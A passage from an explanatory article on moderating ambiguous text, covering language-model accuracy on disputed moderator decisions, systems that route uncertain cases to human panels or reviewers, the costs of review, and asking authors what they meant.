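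Llama 70B, the best of six language models, did little better than guessing on disputes between human moderators. Its F1 score was about 0.51 on these cases, where guessing would give about 0.50, and 0.61 on cases that human moderators had not disputed. It saw the comment and the community's rules but not the surrounding conversation, which may have made intent harder to judge. Alipour and colleagues treated the last action in the log as the correct answer. They found that moderators who reversed a colleague's decision had on average 51 days more experience, and they suggest sending ambiguous cases to several moderators or to experienced ones.

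### Keeping the workload manageable

Having several people check every text would take too much time. Koshy and colleagues built a system, Venire, that predicts how each moderator would vote and recommends a panel only where it expects disagreement. In simulations on a large toxicity dataset, sending a third of the cases to panels made decisions nearly as consistent as sending all of them. On a smaller dataset based on a real community's rule, 60% of the cases had to go to panels to achieve this.

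Human review can cost more than it saves if the items are badly chosen. In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to predict whether a language model's moderation verdict was right, using the language model's token probabilities, its stated confidence and whether it had labelled the case inconclusive. In one test, GPT-4o-mini made 150 errors on about 900 items. The best simple confidence rule sent 331 items to people, and the published scores imply that this caught 117 errors. The trained model sent 148 items and caught 105 errors.

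Bachar and colleagues put the cost of a review at about 0.64 times that of an undetected error. Measured in undetected errors, the combined cost of reviews and missed errors is 150 if every verdict is trusted, 245 under the simple rule and 140 with the trained model. The paper reports a much larger saving, from $132 to $38, but its formula also subtracts the cost of every error that reviewers catch. The reduction in the number of reviews is more dependable than the reported saving.

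The language model could also label each text it doesn't decide with a reason, either too little evidence or an unclear policy. The breakfast sentence needs more evidence, while a vague word such as "smallish" needs a clearer policy. Once the policy is clarified, a person no longer has to review similar texts.

### Showing reviewers the competing readings

A hurried reviewer, like a classifier, may miss a second reading. The system can prevent this by showing both readings, "The breakfast put the guest off the Grand" and "The guest chose the Grand for another reason." The reviewer can then look for evidence that favors one over the other. Liu and colleagues' annotators barely agreed on ambiguous sentences but agreed far more on versions that each spelled out one reading. This suggests that reviewers would judge a stated reading consistently, but they would still have to work out which one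 the writer meant.

The list of possible readings should be short, since far-fetched ones waste the reviewer's time. Hiding the classifier's verdict at first is also safer, because seeing it could anchor the reviewer. Venire does something similar for panels by hiding other moderators' votes until a moderator has voted, though it does show the predicted split.

### Asking the author

Often only the writer knows what an ambiguous sentence means. *Why Don't You Know?* recommends asking the user as the best remedy for ambiguous input. The hotel could ask the guest "Did you stay at the Grand?" This question takes seconds to answer and separates the two readings of the breakfast sentence more reliably than "Was this a complaint?"

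*AppealMod* (Atreja, Im and colleagues, 2023) tested a related idea for four months in a Reddit community of over 29 million users. Banned users who appealed were assigned at random to the usual process or to one that first asked them about their behaviour and the community's rules. About 70% of the second group gave up before a moderator saw their appeal, but moderators granted roughly as many appeals in that group as in the other, so the questions probably deterred few people with a good case.

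A ban gives people a strong reason to reply when asked what they meant, but a hotel guest may ignore an email asking about their comment on breakfast, whichever meaning they intended. The company shouldn't treat silence as evidence that the comment was a complaint. Answers are also less reliable when one reading would hurt the author, because someone accused of breaking a rule has a reason to choose the harmless reading. In that case, a reviewer should give more weight to what the author wrote before the question came up.
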